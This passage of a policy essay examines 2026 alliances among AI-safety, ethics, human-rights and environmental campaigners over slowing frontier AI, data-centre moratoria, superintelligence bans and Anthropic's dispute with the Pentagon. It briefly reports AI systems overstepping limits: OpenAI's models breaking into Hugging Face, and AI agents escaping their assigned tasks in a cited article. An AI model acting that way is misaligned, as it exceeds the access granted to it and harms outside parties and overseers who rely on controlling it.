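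Some of the lack of overlap arises because Pacing the Frontier was a statement by company employees, which few academics or campaigners would be expected to sign. The other three letters all drew on academics and civil society, so their small overlap is better evidence of poor coordination. Pielemeier's organisation helped run the project behind the human rights letter. This gives him an interest in more cooperation, but he was also well placed to see how little there was.

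The letters also give different reasons for worrying about speed. The laboratory employees worried that competition makes it hard for companies to take precautions. The signatories of the human rights letter worried that rapid deployment worsens inequality and leaves countries with weak regulators unable to keep up. A slower pace would help with both problems, but the second group would also want help for those regulators, which a pause in training would not provide.

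### Trusting the warning but not the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow frontier development, and other major developers backed him, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Ethics campaigners had often dismissed such warnings as advertising or an attempt to control regulation.

The digital rights group Fight for the Future had run many campaigns against the use of AI for surveillance and war. In the group's *Statement* (2026), its director, Evan Greer, was still suspicious of the AI companies: "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say." But she thought people should believe their warnings about the danger. She argued that unregulated AI threatens human rights and perhaps humanity itself, whether humans use AI to kill one another or swarms of AI agents do the damage.

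Campaigners can distrust the companies and still believe their warnings. People often give an admission more weight than a promise, because an admission can harm the speaker. The signatories of the moratorium call treated the companies' statements this way, calling the developers' acceptance of a slowdown "a significant admission". A cynic could answer that a warning about a product's power is also good publicity. That objection was stronger before 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. An outside victim could then confirm that something had gone wrong, and campaigners no longer had to rely on executives' word.

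Greer wanted strict regulation rather than a moratorium. It would hold companies responsible for past harm and prevent future harm, without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest developers. Many safety campaigners would find the condition on open models hard to accept, and a licence for frontier training could be the kind of rule she fears. Her group and a safety group could therefore lobby together for regulation in general, but they would probably disagree over the details of a bill.

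### From data centres to advanced AI

Environmental campaigners became involved with frontier AI because of its data centres. These existed long before the AI boom, but they have become much larger. According to Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), the largest data centre in 2010 could draw 0.1 gigawatts of power, and the chip company Nvidia recently announced plans for one a hundred times larger.

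The older objections to data centres apply whatever the computers inside are calculating. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a form letter for the American environmental group's supporters to send to lawmakers, argues that data centres strain water supplies, raise electricity bills, worsen climate change and disrupt communities. It asks Congress to pass the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt new data centres until comprehensive regulations are in place. Other groups campaigning for the bill include Demand Progress and People Power United, according to Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the “Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act”*. In November 2026, more than 160 groups opposed AI data centres on public land. Gladstone's *160+ Groups to Congress* (2026) quotes the complaint that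 technology companies see such land "as a way around growing opposition".

A week later, the same environmental group shifted its criticism from the buildings to the technology. In *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*, Schlosberg and Jones (2026) argued that AI advances by companies like Anthropic threaten the economy, democracy and the planet, and that political leaders must take control. They criticised Anthropic despite its public warnings. Kirsten Stade's Resilience article takes a similar approach. It opens with AI agents that escaped their assigned tasks, describes a possible risk to human existence, and then discusses energy, water and pollution. Stade's organisation, which opposes endless economic growth, has proposed a Limits to AI Act to address both kinds of threat.

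A halt to new data centres would be a crude limit on AI development. Frontier training needs huge numbers of chips, so a shortage of buildings to house them would slow it. But companies also use data centres to serve customers, and a company short of computing power might restrict customers' use to protect its next training run. A halt in the United States could also push construction abroad, where the environmental damage would affect people in other countries and American inspectors would have no authority.

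This alliance could also end quickly, as Stix and Maas warned. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has called for a national moratorium until data centres no longer harm the country's "air, water, and power bills" (quoted in Food & Water Watch's *Representative Pallone*). If a company built its own solar plant, recycled its cooling water and paid for every new power line, it would come close to meeting Pallone's condition, but a safety campaigner would still want to know what AI systems it was training.

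Sanders has taken up both causes. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to an account of the bill that circulated that day, it would pause AI development throughout the United States, ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, and send violators to prison for 20 years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) opposed it in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, though he is a prominent critic of the industry. He thought a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, might be necessary, and he wanted a government agency for AI, but he considered a permanent ban by one country excessive. Even people who agree on a pause can therefore disagree about how long it should last and what other countries must do first.

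Safety campaigners have also used ethics campaigners' arguments. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, is collecting signatures through Team Human, a campaign led by popular video makers. The campaign's *#TeamHuman* asks visitors how many scams, deepfakes and undermined elections they will accept, and how many children will grow up shaped by algorithms their parents did not choose. The statement visitors sign asks only for a global slowdown through international agreements. Ethics campaigners who contribute their arguments to such a petition would be wise to ask that it include one of their own demands in return.

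### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In early 2026 Anthropic, a company closely associated with AI safety, got into a dispute with the US Department of Defense over its refusal to drop restrictions on the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Mainstream's *Pro-Human Declaration outlines roadmap for responsible AI development* (2026) reports that the declaration's organisers had finished their text shortly before this dispute, which drew attention to the lack of clear rules on AI.

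Ethics campaigners had for years wanted companies to refuse such work, and Anthropic's position gave them some support. The June statement on warfare quoted the company's view that frontier systems are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

But Anthropic's limits were much narrower than theirs. A weapon is fully autonomous if it selects and attacks a target without a person's decision. That definition excludes software that suggests hundreds of targets for an officer to approve, which the June signatories also wanted to stop. The company and the campaigners could therefore both oppose fully autonomous weapons and still disagree about most of the military AI in use.

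The argument from unreliability also weakens as models improve, just as the argument from bias did with face recognition, so a company that objected only to errors would eventually have no reason to refuse.

Anthropic's restrictions were also terms set by a supplier, and a government that dislikes them can look for another supplier or put pressure on the company. A law against AI surveillance would bind both the department and every supplier. The public wouldn't have to rely on one company's principles, which should appeal to campaigners like Greer, who don't trust the companies.

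### What the alliances have achieved

The coalitions agree most firmly about who should make decisions about AI. The 2023 pause letter and the reply to it both objected to leaving these decisions to technology executives. The moratorium's signatories insist that a handful of companies must not determine "what level of danger the public should accept". Both coalitions therefore favor binding law, independent inspection and legal liability, which can serve either community.

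The two communities have not settled what should happen once a model passes inspection. Some members would then welcome superintelligence, while others want workers or local residents to be able to refuse it. They also disagree about open models, and no joint statement specifies which demand its signatories would give up if a government offered only half of what they asked for. That is the most likely test of their cooperation, since a legislature could easily offer a law that covers frontier models but not welfare software, or the reverse.

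Public opinion appears to be on their side. In a poll published with the Pro-Human Declaration, 69% of 1,004 likely American voters wanted a ban on superintelligence until it is proven safe. When asked to choose, 80% preferred humans in charge with strong oversight, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Few people would reject "humans in charge", so the wording partly explains the size of that majority.

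The political results are modest. The data-centre campaign has a bill in each house of Congress and the support of a senior committee member, whose party won the November elections. The campaigns on frontier AI have led mostly to speeches. After world leaders talked at the United Nations about reining in the race to superintelligence, Aguirre (2026), writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but added that the situation required practical solutions. No government has imposed the moratorium that civil society groups demanded five days later. The signatories of the Red Lines call wanted governments to reach an agreement with real enforcement by the end of 2026, but in early December there was no sign of one.
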